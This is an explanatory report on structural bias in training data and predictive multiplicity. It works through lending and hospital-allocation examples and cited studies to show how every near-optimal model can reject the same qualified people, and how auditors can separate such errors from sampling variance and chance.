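# When every accurate model rejects the same qualified people: structural bias in training data and how to detect it

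## What it means for every good model to misjudge the same qualified person

A risk model uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely that person is to meet some standard. Lenders use such models to predict who will repay, employers to predict who will do well in a job, and hospitals to predict which patients will need extra care. Developers fit the models to records of earlier cases. Two teams working from the same records will often produce different models that are about equally accurate. Many researchers see this as good for applicants, since someone rejected by one accurate model may be accepted by another. But if the records misrepresent some people, which is a form of structural bias, every accurate model built from those records can misjudge them in the same way, and switching models won't help.

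Qualified people here are those who in fact meet the standard behind the decision, such as applicants who would repay the loan or patients who need the care.

### From features to a decision

A model's inputs are features, such as income, length of credit history or past diagnoses. Its training data pairs the features of past cases with a recorded outcome, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", and the model learns to predict the probability of that outcome. The textbook chapter *Classification* compares the ideal prediction to a lookup table that shows how often the outcome occurs among people with each combination of features. Real models only approximate this table, because there are far too many combinations for any data set to cover. But even the ideal table has only one entry per combination, so two people with the same features get the same probability.

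Turning the probability into a decision requires a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the usual rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost given the predicted probability. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. If the chance of repayment is p, a loan earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is zero at p = 0.80. Below 0.80, the lender expects to lose money. A ratio of four to one is not unusual. The German credit data in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial from the machine-learning software library scikit-learn, come with a ratio of five to one, which would put the threshold at about 0.83.

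### A lender and a thousand short credit files

Suppose this lender has 100,000 applicants and approves everyone with a predicted repayment rate of 0.80 or more. Of these applicants, 1,000 have short credit files and identical features; 700 of them would repay and 300 would default. A well-fitted model gives all 1,000 a prediction of 0.70, which is the group's actual repayment rate, so the lender rejects all of them, including the 700 who would have repaid.

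The thousand applicants look the same on these features, so any model gives them all the same score, and a fixed threshold approves all of them or none. Approving them all would earn 700 units and lose 1,200, a net loss of 500, so rejecting them is the lender's best choice with the information it has. If the lender could tell the 700 who would repay from the 300 who would default, it would earn 700 units from people it now rejects.

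The thousand are invented, but thin files are common. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimate that 2.7 percent of US adults had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8 percent had a record but no score. Some of those people had files that had gone stale, while 3.9 percent of all adults, roughly 10 million people, had files with too little information.

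### Why accurate models differ

Accuracy is an average over many people, so models that make different mistakes can be equally accurate. Two models can each be wrong about 10,000 of the lender's 100,000 applicants without being wrong about the same 10,000. If their mistakes don't overlap at all, they disagree about 20,000 applicants.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, trace the variety to developers' choices: which features to include, which records to train on, what type of model to use, even which random numbers start the training. A different choice may well have led to a model that performs as well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, find it in many real data sets.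 Unpredictable outcomes also contribute, because they leave a larger fraction of the candidate models looking about equally good, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). The number of models can be large, with roughly 2 million in one collection of decision trees in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026).

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that predictions vary most near the decision threshold, and that the variation falls disproportionately on people from minority groups. If the threshold were 0.80, an applicant could easily score 0.79 under one model and 0.81 under another. Predictive multiplicity is not always severe, however. In *Model Multiplicity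 and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built a range of similarly accurate alternatives to a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to predict reoffending. These models agreed with one another far more than they would in the theoretical worst case.

Agreement among good models is no evidence that their features were good enough. Black and colleagues prove that as models approach the best possible predictor for a given set of features, they also approach one another. They add that real models are usually far enough from that point to leave plenty of room for disagreement. For the thousand short-file applicants, the best possible prediction from the available features is 0.70, so better training moves every model's prediction toward 0.70 and therefore toward rejecting them.

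### The claim

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what people hope to gain from having many good models. A decision-maker could pick the one that discriminates least, different employers could use different models so that nobody is shut out everywhere, or someone could average them all. The paper starts from the case where qualified people outnumber the places. For example, there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally useful to an employer who only wants qualified staff. The paper argues that choosing among near-optimal models can reach only an unrepresentative part of these equally useful selections, for three reasons. The one that matters here is structural bias in the features and training data, which may lead every near-optimal model to treat some qualified people as "inherently risky". The second is that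 developers can only sample the near-optimal models, and they judge them on past data that may differ from the cases the models are later used on. The third is that decision-makers nearly always take the top-ranked candidates and never draw lots.

The paper tests this on hospital data, where places are scarce and some qualified patients must go without whichever model is used. The lender example removes that scarcity, so none of the 700 is denied a loan because the loans ran out.

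"High risk" means different things in lending and healthcare. In lending, a high-risk applicant is one who probably won't repay. A hospital's "high-risk care management" programme is meant for patients at high medical risk and excludes those with low predicted need. Jain and colleagues use the term both ways, describing the programme's intended patients as high-risk and also saying that models misclassify wrongly excluded patients as high-risk. From here on, "high risk" means that a model rates the person as unlikely to be qualified, so a sick patient who is predicted to stay healthy is high risk.

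### How literally to take "every good model"

The claim is about all near-optimal models, so it depends on where near-optimal stops. The usual definition fixes a kind of model, finds the one with the lowest error, and admits every other model f for which

error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε

where ε, the tolerance, is a small number. The literature calls the result the Rashomon set. There are variants. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures from any satisfactory reference model and leaves the size of ε to the application. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) allows ε to be a fixed amount or a percentage of the best model's error. In their case study Jain and colleagues used a fixed 0.01 and found roughly 800 to 1,700 qualifying models with each search method they tried. Their error measure was cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model puts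 less probability on what actually happened.

A tolerance of 0.01 is very loose for a small group. If the lender's best model is changed only to give the 1,000 applicants a score of 0.80 instead of 0.70, their average penalty rises by about 0.028. Averaged over all 100,000 applicants, the increase is about 0.0003, around one thirty-fifth of the tolerance. The altered model therefore counts as near-optimal, and it approves all 1,000. So the claim that every near-optimal model rejects these people, taken literally, is false at ε = 0.01. It becomes true only at a tolerance below about 0.0003.

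Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce the altered model, because it favours 0.70 for this group, the score that fits the data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the full set of near-optimal models from the empirical set, which contains only those that the chosen training procedures reach. A finding that "all" good models reject someone is nearly always about the empirical set. In the lender example, that set consists of models that score the thousand close to 0.70. The altered model would accept the 700 by lending to the whole thousand at a loss, without identifying any of the 700.

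Raising the tolerance also never removes models from the set, so the number of people whom every model rejects can only fall or stay the same. A count reported without its tolerance and search method means very little.

### Three meanings of bias

Statistical bias is a property of the type of model. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) defines it as the gap between the typical prediction, over many possible training samples, and the best possible prediction from the same features. For example, fitting a straight line to a curved relationship produces statistical bias, which a more flexible model can remove. The lender's model has no statistical bias for the thousand, because 0.70 is the best possible prediction.

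Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and whether people are qualified. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) distinguishes it from random recording errors and reserves the term for gaps that differ between groups, but this report also includes gaps that affect everyone alike. One of that paper's examples is an algorithm that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Another well-known example is the use of re-arrest to measure reoffending, which Singh and Castillo object to because an arrest isn't a conviction and arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. Testing the model against the same records won't expose the problem, because a model can predict the stand-in well and still be inaccurate about the real outcome when the gap between them isn't random (*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, 2023). Including each person's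 group as a feature doesn't solve the problem either. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a medical risk score that included race and ethnicity but was still too low for every group when checked against blood tests and doctors' diagnoses, with the largest gaps for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

Structural bias is any fault in the features or recorded outcomes that more data of the same kind would not remove. It includes label bias and features that carry too little information to tell people apart. The lender has the second problem, since ten times as many short-file records would only make its estimate of 0.70 more precise. Jain and colleagues use the term more loosely and include data sets with too few minority patients. Part of that problem is a shortage of records, which collecting more would fix, so that part falls outside the definition used here. Readers from employment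 law may know another usage. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) reports a scheme by Kim in which "statistical bias" means reliance on senseless correlations, and the example of "structural bias" is an employer's seemingly reasonable preference for people who live nearby.

The goal is to find shared blind spots, which are sets of qualified people whom all near-optimal models label high risk because of structural bias.

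### Why technical papers file it under noise

Structural bias often appears under another name in the technical literature, such as noise. Chen and colleagues divide a model's error into statistical bias, variance and noise. Variance is the part that changes with the training sample, and noise is the part that remains even with the best possible prediction. The lender's model has no statistical bias on the thousand. If it gives them 0.70 whatever the sample, it has no variance either, so all of its error about them counts as noise.

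Chen and colleagues describe "noise", or "irreducible error", as the effect of variables that nobody observed, and note that measuring some of those variables can reduce the error below its apparent minimum. The term therefore covers both chance and structural bias. Some of the 300 defaults may be due to chance, such as a layoff or an illness after the loan, which no application form could have revealed. Others may reflect structural bias, where applicants already differed in ways the lender could have asked about, such as years of rent paid on time. The noise figure alone doesn't show how many defaults are of each kind.

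Label bias is even harder to see in this scheme, because statistical bias, variance and noise are all measured against the recorded outcome, which is assumed to be correct. Chen and colleagues place historical bias in labels outside the scope of their paper. If the records are wrong, a model can score well on all three measures and still misjudge people.

### The order of the checks

Someone who suspects a shared blind spot has to rule out more ordinary explanations first. They have to check the recorded outcomes before the features, because any test of the features relies on those outcomes.

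1. Build a varied set of accurate models and count the qualified people whom all of them reject.
2. Find out whether more data of the same kind would shrink that count, and how much of it is chance.
3. Check whether past decisions distorted the recorded outcomes.
4. Check whether the features can identify qualified people among those rejected.
5. Search for affected people outside the groups that anyone thought to name.
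6. See whether other employers, lenders or vendors reject the same people.
7. Choose a remedy to match the cause.

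## Building a varied set of accurate models and counting who is always rejected

The first check calculates the percentage of people who turned out to be qualified but whom every accurate model would have rejected. Because this requires knowing who is qualified, it can't be calculated for new applicants, only for past cases, such as borrowers who have finished repaying or patients whose illnesses are now on record. At this stage, the check treats those records as correct.

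### The procedure

1. Choose the kind of model, the measure of error and the tolerance, and write them down before looking at any results.
2. Split the past cases into three parts: one to train models on, one to measure their error on, and one to count people in.
3. Train many models, each time changing something that a developer could reasonably have done differently.
4. Keep every model whose error is within the tolerance of the best one.
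5. Apply the real decision rule to each model's scores. A lender approves everyone above a threshold, while a programme with k places takes the k top-ranked people.
6. Count the qualified people whom none of the models selects, and divide by the number of qualified people.

It also helps to record how many models select each person. The count in step 6 leaves out someone selected by one model in a thousand, even though nearly all the models reject them.

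Step 3 takes the most work. Singh and Castillo sort the available methods into those that list every near-optimal model, those that sample from the set and those that search it for models with a particular property. Listing them all is feasible only for simple kinds of model, such as small decision trees and sets of if-then rules. For anything larger, most people sample. Jain and colleagues tried four ways of doing so:

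- Vary the features. They built simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for a limited number of features, and let different systems use different features.
- Vary the training sample. They drew many random resamples of the training records (bootstrapping) and trained a neural network on each.
- Vary the order of the records. They reshuffled the data between passes of training and treated the network's predictions after each pass as a separate model, which avoids retraining from scratch.
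- Vary the weights, which are the network's internal numbers. They took a trained network and nudged its weights to raise one person's score, stopping when the error went past the tolerance.

### Computing the best case for one person

A sample of models can miss the one that would have selected someone, so it can overcount the people who are always rejected, but never undercount them, for the chosen class and tolerance. For simple models, calculating the best result that any near-optimal model could give a particular person avoids this error.

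Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, do this for linear regression, where a person's score is a weighted sum of his or her features. Write x for the features, w for the weights and w₀ for the best weights. Once the features are rescaled to be uncorrelated and of equal size, the total squared error of any other weights exceeds the minimum by exactly the squared distance between w and w₀. The near-optimal models therefore fill a ball of radius √ε around w₀, and the highest score that any of them gives the person is

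best-case score = x·w₀ + √ε ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector. If the decision rule is a fixed threshold, that settles the matter. A person whose best-case score is below the threshold gets a rejection from every near-optimal linear model.

When places are limited, it is harder to tell who is always rejected, because changing the model's weights changes everyone else's score too. Watson-Daniels and colleagues define top-k ambiguity as the share of people who are in the top k under one near-optimal model and outside it under another. To find these people, they first rule out anyone who clearly can't reach the top k. One person's lead over another can shrink by at most √ε times the distance between their features. If a rival leads by 0.15 and that lead can shrink by at most 0.10, the rival stays ahead in every near-optimal model. Anyone with k or more such rivals can never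 get in. For each remaining person, they try the near-optimal model that gives that person the highest score. If that doesn't settle whether the person can get in, they run an integer programme, a slower but exact search for the best rank the person could reach.

They call people whom no model selects "stable" unselected points, and they regard that stability as strong justification for the decision because it doesn't depend on which model is chosen. This is much too reassuring in the case of the lender's thousand short-file applicants, because a blind spot shared by all the models would produce equally stable rejections.

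Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, cover logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. They define a person's viable prediction range as running from the lowest to the highest probability that any near-optimal model gives that person. To estimate it, they refit the model repeatedly, forcing the person's probability to 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and check each time whether the overall error stays within the tolerance. A lender with a fixed threshold of 0.80 could use just one refit per rejected applicant, to find the best model that gives the applicant a score of at least 0.80. If that model's error exceeds the tolerance, every near-optimal logistic regression rejects the applicant.

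A person's predicted risk can vary widely between near-optimal models. In data on sleep apnoea, with a tolerance of 1 percent, 95.8 percent of people had a predicted risk that would change by at least 20 percentage points under some near-optimal model. But no single model would change the risk that much for more than 1.2 percent of them. Because different people's predictions change under different models, a modest random sample is likely to miss many of the models that would produce these changes.

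*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) extends exact search to scoring systems and decision diagrams (relatives of decision trees). It measures error as the number of wrong predictions. Earlier exact methods used smoother measures that are easier to optimise, but Langlade and colleagues argue that these tend to make the near-optimal set look smaller than it is. They search for the fairest and least fair models, but the same method could search for the model that treats one applicant best. It requires writing the training problem as a mathematical programme, so sampling remains the practical choice for neural networks.

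A deliberate search can find accurate models that disagree about many people. In data on rearrest, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports a linear model within 1 percent of the best that gives 17 percent of people a different prediction. In theory, the disagreement can be even greater. Langlade and colleagues cite a proof that a near-optimal model can disagree with the best one on a share of people equal to twice the best model's error plus the extra error allowed, so an error of 25 percent leaves room for disagreement on half of them. Singh and Castillo found much more agreement when they pooled 78 models within 0.01 of the best for the Catalan prisons. Two models drawn at random agreed on 91 percent of people, and nearly 70 percent of people got the same prediction from all 78. The results aren't directly comparable, since the data differ and Singh and Castillo also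 required their models to have small gaps in error rates between groups. They suggest that such requirements may be part of the reason for the agreement. The other part is that the models' mistakes largely overlap, which could result from either a shared blind spot or ordinary chance.

### The hospital study

Jain and colleagues ran the sampling procedure on semi-synthetic records based on those of a large academic hospital that enrols some patients in a programme of extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who first studied the hospital, could not release real patient files, so they published artificial ones that closely mirror them.

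Patients counted as qualified if they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year, which was true of 32 percent. The study predicted illness because cost, the usual stand-in for it, had turned out to be racially biased. The models used 23 features from the year before, which did not include race. Thirteen were types of medical cost, such as pharmacy or emergency care, and the others covered sex, age band, high blood pressure and the number of active illnesses.

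Jain and colleagues split the data in ten different ways, each time using 60 percent for training, 20 for measuring error and 20 for testing. From each test portion they drew 25 groups of 1,000 patients, for 250 simulations in total. In the main setting, each model gave the programme's 250 places per group to its top-ranked patients. They measured the tolerance of 0.01 from the error of the best model found by the same method, which was typically about 0.28.

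| What varies between models | Near-optimal models | Different selections | Qualified patients whom all models reject | Agreement between two selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,674 | 502 | 10.3% | 0.95 |
| Training sample | 997 | 997 | 16.3% | 0.97 |
| Order of records | 959 | 75 | 28.5% | 0.99 |
| Weights | 999 | 54 | 26.5% | 0.99 |

The last column gives the probability that two randomly chosen selections treat the same patient the same way.

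These percentages should be compared with the share of qualified patients that a single model rejects. A single model gave about 219 of the 250 places, or 87.7 percent, to qualified patients, so it rejected about 101 of the 320 who qualified, or 31.5 percent. Shuffling the records barely reduced that number, since all 959 models still rejected the same 91 qualified patients, about ten fewer than a single model did. Varying the features reduced it by nearly seventy.

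Neither the number of models nor the number of different selections is a good guide to how varied a set of models is. Resampling the training data gave 997 different selections, but more patients were missing from all of them than from all 502 selections that came from varying the features. A likely reason is that models with different features rank people on different grounds, while resampled models mostly reorder people near the cut-off. An auditor can also combine methods. A pooled count would include only patients whom all four methods always reject, so pooling these sets would have brought the figure to 10.3 percent or less.

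That 10.3 percent depends on some unusual models. When the features varied, 79.7 percent of qualified patients were selected by some models and rejected by others, even though two random selections agreed on about 95 percent of all patients. With 1,674 models, a single unusual one is enough to take a patient off the always-rejected list. Watson-Daniels and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, had used the same hospital data with ordinary linear regression and found far less disagreement between models. For a model predicting chronic illness, the share of selected patients whom some near-optimal alternative would drop levelled off just above 1 percent. Their tolerance and number of places were different, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the choice of model class clearly has a very large effect.

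### How much of the count is scarcity

With 250 places for 320 qualified patients, even a perfect model has to reject 70 of them, or 21.9 percent. A typical model rejects 101 qualified patients, 70 because of the shortage and 31 because unqualified patients took their places.

The 70 who miss out could be different people each time, because the shortage alone doesn't determine who they are. But models that rank patients by how likely they are to qualify will tend to put someone with five illnesses ahead of someone with two. A qualified patient with two illnesses may therefore be rejected every time without any model scoring him wrongly, in which case he isn't part of a blind spot.

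Jain and colleagues also tried settings with more places than qualified patients, which make a better test. The table shows the share of qualified patients whom every model rejects. In the rows with 190 qualified patients, the standard is stricter and requires three or more illnesses.

| Places | Qualified patients | Features vary | Training sample varies | Order varies | Weights vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
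| 250 | 320 | 10.3% | 16.3% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| 250 | 190 | 5.0% | 7.7% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 320 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| 500 | 190 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

In the last row, there are more than twice as many places as qualified patients, so a patient with at least three illnesses misses out only if every model ranks them in the bottom half. This happens to between two and five of the 190. Their rejections are much more likely to reflect an error common to all the models than those of the 10 to 30 percent in the main setting, though some of these patients may have been healthy the year before and fallen ill without warning.

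At the other extreme, with 100 places for 550 qualified patients, every weight-perturbed model rejected the same 81.1 percent of them. This does not by itself show bias, because even a perfect model would have had to turn away 81.8 percent. Anyone checking a programme with few places should therefore repeat the count with a much larger hypothetical number of places and see who is still rejected.

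### A benchmark that needs hindsight

Jain and colleagues judge their models against what they call equal-utility allocations. These are all the ways of filling the places that include the same number of qualified people as the models managed. With n candidates of whom n′ are qualified, and k places of which k′ go to qualified people, the number of such allocations is

C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′)

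where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. With ten candidates, six of them qualified, and five places, four of which go to qualified people, there are 15 × 4 = 60. The number grows very quickly. For 100 people, half of them qualified, and 25 places, 21 of which go to qualified people, it is about 2 × 10¹⁹.

Two allocations drawn at random from this set agree about a patient with probability 0.80, while two of the models agree with probability 0.95 to 0.99. Jain and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the models keep selecting the same people when many other selections would have been as good.

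The 0.80 follows from the figures already given. A random equal-utility allocation includes each qualified patient with probability 219/320, or 0.68, and each unqualified patient with probability 31/680, or about 0.05. Two such allocations agree about a qualified patient 57 percent of the time and about an unqualified one 91 percent of the time, or 80 percent across all patients. The benchmark therefore picks qualified patients at fifteen times the rate of unqualified ones and uses no other information about them, which is possible only if the outcomes are already known. The gap between 0.80 and 0.95 thus combines the effects of structural bias, scarcity and unpredictability, and we can't tell from the gap how large each effect is. A partial lottery in the same study, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes, reached 0.94.

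Jain and colleagues accept that decision-makers may not be able to find all these allocations with the information they have. They argue that knowing such allocations exist should push people to collect better information. That is a fair use of the benchmark, but it can't be used to estimate how many people a model misjudged for structural reasons.

The comparison by race has the same weakness. For each selection, the study divides the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected White patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. The lowest ratio for any near-optimal model was 1.12 when the features or the training sample varied, 1.19 for shuffled records and 1.18 for perturbed weights. The equal-utility benchmark reached 0.86, but it chose patients by how many illnesses they would actually have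 in the coming year. The benchmark is also not a true minimum. With 100 places instead of 250, the feature-subset models reached 0.92, below the benchmark's 0.95. The ratios also varied between simulations, with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

All the near-optimal models gave Black patients systematically lower scores than equally sick White patients, and this finding doesn't depend on the benchmark. Because the comparison holds illness fixed, neither scarcity nor a difference in health between the groups explains it. The models weren't given race and weren't predicting cost, so the most likely cause is the features, especially the thirteen that record past spending. This is the study's best evidence of structural bias. But a lower score doesn't always lead to rejection, so it doesn't show how many patients are always rejected because of that bias.

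### What the tolerance lets in

Under cross-entropy, a tolerance of 0.01 allowed a model that approves all 1,000 of the lender's short-file applicants. The same thing can happen if the lender measures error in money. Approving the whole group loses 500 units, or 0.005 per applicant across all 100,000 applicants. With a tolerance of 0.01 units per applicant, a model that approves the group passes, so no qualified person in it is always rejected. With a tolerance of 0.004, that model fails if the other decisions are already the best available, and 700 qualified people in the group are always rejected.

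More generally, approving one person with repayment probability p earns 5p − 4 units on average, so reversing the best decision for m such people out of N applicants costs

m × |5p − 4| / N

units per applicant. A small group is cheap to reverse. Had there been only 100 short files, approving them all would have cost 0.0005 per applicant, and even a strict tolerance might have let it through. There is a trace of this in the 2022 paper by Watson-Daniels and colleagues. Of the people who shared their features with more than 20 others in the data, fewer than 10 percent had predictions that could change substantially, whereas in data on rearrest the figure was 98 percent for Hispanic people, 49 percent for White people and 39 percent for Black people. A count of always-rejected people is thus likely to understate the problem for small or unusual groups.

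The measure of error matters just as much. If the lender counted wrong decisions, rejecting the thousand would produce 700 mistakes and approving them 300, so approving them would reduce the error by 0.004 per applicant. With the cross-entropy measure from the first section, raising the group's score to 0.80 increases the error by about 0.0003. The same thousand people can be always rejected, sometimes rejected or rightly approved depending on the error measure, which an auditor might choose without much thought. For a question about decisions, the error measure should weight each kind of mistake as the decision does.

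Published studies set the tolerance differently. Singh and Castillo tried values from 0.01 to 0.05. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) recommends 0.016 for one data set because the models' average accuracy peaked there. That criterion suits prediction but is unrelated to who is always rejected. Watson-Daniels and colleagues (2022) give the most principled advice, which is to base the tolerance on how uncertain the best model's performance is, for instance by measuring how much it changes across random resamples of the data.

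Even that can be too generous. Suppose the lender also approves 60,000 other people, 90 percent of whom repay. Because of luck in who repays, its total profit has a standard deviation of about 370 units. A tolerance of two standard deviations is about 0.007 per applicant, which admits the model that approves all the short files. But the two models differ only on the thousand short files, where the standard deviation is about 72 units, so a loss of 500 is clearly more than luck. It is better to compare models on the people they disagree about than on their totals, and to report the count of people who are always rejected at several tolerances.

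### With no limit on the kind of model

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) counts any list of yes-or-no decisions about the N people in a data set as a model, so there are 2^N models. A model is near-optimal if its expected accuracy is within ε of the best possible predictor's. That predictor assigns yes to everyone whose probability p of a positive outcome is above one half. Reversing its decision for one person lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|/N, which is zero when p is one half and almost 1/N when p is close to 0 or 1.

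From this they derive how often a given person's decision differs from the best predictor's across the whole set. When N is large, the share of near-optimal models that reverse it is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(C × |2p − 1|))

where C depends on the data and falls as the tolerance rises. With C at 10, for example, someone with p = 0.6 gets a different decision from about 12 percent of the models, and someone with p = 0.9 from about 0.03 percent. The share is always below one half and never zero.

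Since it is never zero, no one is rejected by every model in this set. The count in step 6 would therefore be zero for any large data set, however biased the features. For the claim about every near-optimal model to be true, it needs a limit on the kind of model as well as a tight tolerance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may never reach many of the models in their set. Their formula also assumes that predictions vary almost continuously from person to person, which would not hold for a thousand identical credit files.

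They then applied the formula to real data. At a tolerance of 0.02, an average near-optimal model reversed 12 percent of decisions in a German credit data set, 7 percent in a set of census income records known as Adult, and 5 percent in a set of health records. These shares are well above 2 percent because reversing a decision near p = 0.5 uses up very little of the tolerance. With a larger tolerance, decisions can also change for people about whom the data are much clearer. In the credit data, practically no one with a probability below 0.4 or above 0.6 had any chance of a different decision at the smallest tolerance they plotted, but people anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 had some chance at the largest.

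However, Dai and colleagues prove that when the data set is large, the average model in the set is less accurate than the best one by almost the full tolerance. If an auditor allows a loss of two percentage points of accuracy and draws models at random from this set, most of them will be about two points worse than the best, and some people will avoid being counted as always rejected only because of that lost accuracy.

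## Telling a structural error from sampling variance and chance

The first check produces a list of qualified people whom every accurate model rejected. Some may be on the list because the training data included too few people like them, or an unrepresentative few, and more records would take them off it. Others may have repaid a loan or fallen ill when nothing known at the time could have predicted it. Only the people who remain after an auditor has accounted for sampling variance and chance are candidates for a structural error shared by the models.

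### Dividing a group's error into three parts

The decomposition by Chen and colleagues gives sampling variance a term of its own. Imagine drawing many training samples of the same size, training a model on each, and comparing the models' predictions for a person with features x. Write ŷ for one model's prediction and ỹ for the typical prediction, which is the average for scores and the majority vote for yes-or-no decisions. Write y* for the best prediction that anyone could make from x, and Y for the recorded outcome. If L(a, b) is the penalty when a and b differ, then

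noise: N(x) = average of L(y*, Y) over people with features x

statistical bias: B(x) = L(y*, ỹ)

variance: V(x) = average of L(ỹ, ŷ) over training samples

Theorem 1 of the paper states that a group's expected error is the sum of its averages of these terms. For group a,

error(a) = N(a) + B(a) + V(a)

and the gap in error between groups 0 and 1 is

| (N(0) − N(1)) + (B(0) − B(1)) + (V(0) − V(1)) |

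These are plain averages for squared error and weighted averages for yes-or-no decisions. For example, variance has a negative weight wherever the typical prediction differs from the best one, because a model that departs from the typical prediction there is correct more often.

If the bias term is large, the remedy is a more flexible type of model. If the variance term is large, the remedy is more training records, preferably from the group with the larger error. If noise dominates, neither remedy will help, and the remaining option is to measure something new about each person.

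By Proposition 1, if two groups have different amounts of noise (N(0) ≠ N(1)), no model can have equal expected errors for both unless it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. This is because the errors are equal only if differences in bias and variance cancel the difference in noise, and the best predictor has no bias or variance. Suppose the lender has a second group of applicants who repay 95 percent of the time. Under squared error, their noise is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, while the noise for the short-file applicants is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Without new features, the lender can equalise the two groups' errors only by making less accurate predictions for at least one of them.

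### What more records do to the thousand applicants

The earlier sections assumed that the lender knew the short-file repayment rate to be 0.70. In practice, a model has to estimate it from past cases. Suppose it has 25 cases and uses the share who repaid as its estimate. It approves the group if at least 20 of the 25 (80 percent) repaid, which happens in about 19 percent of training samples when the true rate is 0.70. With 100 cases, about 1.6 percent of samples lead to approval. With 10,000, practically none do, because the estimate would have to be more than 20 standard deviations too high.

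Under squared error, the decomposition for this group is

error = 0.21 + 0 + 0.21/n

where n is the number of past cases. The variance is 0.0084 with 25 cases and 0.000021 with 10,000, while the noise stays at 0.21.

More data helps the lender but hurts the qualified applicants. Rejecting all thousand applicants forgoes 700 units, and approving them all loses 1,200 on defaults. With more past cases, the lender is less likely to approve them all by mistake, so its expected cost falls from about 797 units with 25 cases to 708 with 100 and 700 with 10,000. The average number of qualified applicants who get a loan also falls, from about 135 to 12 to none, because they get one only when the lender's estimate is wrong.

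Counting the people whom every model rejects can miss a structural error when the training samples are small. Suppose an auditor trains 100 models, each on a fresh sample with 100 short-file cases. About 98 percent of the models reject the group, but in about four audits out of five at least one model approves it, so the count leaves out all 700 of the group's qualified people. With 10,000 short-file cases per sample, the count includes them every time. A count that rises as the training samples grow is evidence of a structural error, because a shortage of records would make the count fall.

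By comparison, a lender ought to approve a group that repays 85 percent of the time. With 25 past cases, about 16 percent of samples would lead the lender to reject the group. That falls to about 7 percent with 100 cases and practically zero with 10,000. An auditor can therefore train models on a quarter, a half and all of the available records and see whether a person's rejection rate rises or falls.

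How many records are enough depends on how far the group's true rate is from the threshold. If the true rate is p and the distance is g, the estimate lands on the wrong side in about one sample in 1,000 when

n ≈ p(1 − p) × (3.1 / g)²

For the short-file applicants, g is 0.10 and n is about 200. For a group that repays 78 percent of the time, g is 0.02 and n is about 4,100. Because n counts only cases from the group itself, a data set with a million rows may still contain too few.

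### Redrawing the training data

The most direct test for variance is to collect fresh samples, train a model on each and see whether the decision changes. This is often impossible, as *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) explains, because each past outcome is a single draw from a probability. For example, a borrower with a 70 percent chance of repaying either repaid or didn't. A lender may be able to find new borrowers, but it can't rerun an old loan.

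George and colleagues propose that an auditor fit a model, use its predicted probabilities to generate a new set of outcomes for the same people, refit the model, and repeat. They call the variance of a person's prediction across the refitted models "regret". Regret tends to be larger for people whose true probability is near one half and for people with few others like them in the data. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) extends the idea to decision trees, whose predictions jump at the boundaries between branches.

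This method is limited because it assumes the first model's probabilities are roughly right. If that model predicts only 0 or 1, every redrawn data set is identical and the estimated regret is zero. For the short-file applicants, the method would keep drawing outcomes at a rate near 0.70, which would show how stable the estimate is but could never show that the thousand applicants consist of two kinds of borrower.

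Bootstrapping, which resamples whole records with replacement, is the more common substitute for drawing fresh samples. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* compares the two on artificial data in which half the people have random outcomes, so good models' predictions for these people should be evenly divided. Ten thousand decision trees trained on one fixed sample mostly agreed even about these people. When each tree was trained on a fresh sample, the predictions were evenly divided, as they should be, and just 200 bootstrapped trees came close to that result.

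The fixed-sample result matters for any finding that "every model" rejects someone, because the models may agree only because they share one unlucky sample. The group in the earlier example repays 85 percent of the time. If only 18 of its 25 past borrowers happened to repay, the lender could train a thousand models on those records, with different algorithms and random seeds, and every model that fits them well would predict about 0.72 and reject the group. Bootstrapping reveals how much the rejection depends on the sample, since about 26 percent of resamples contain 20 or more repayments and lead to approval. The 95 percent confidence interval for the repayment rate is also wide, running from about 0.51 to 0.88.

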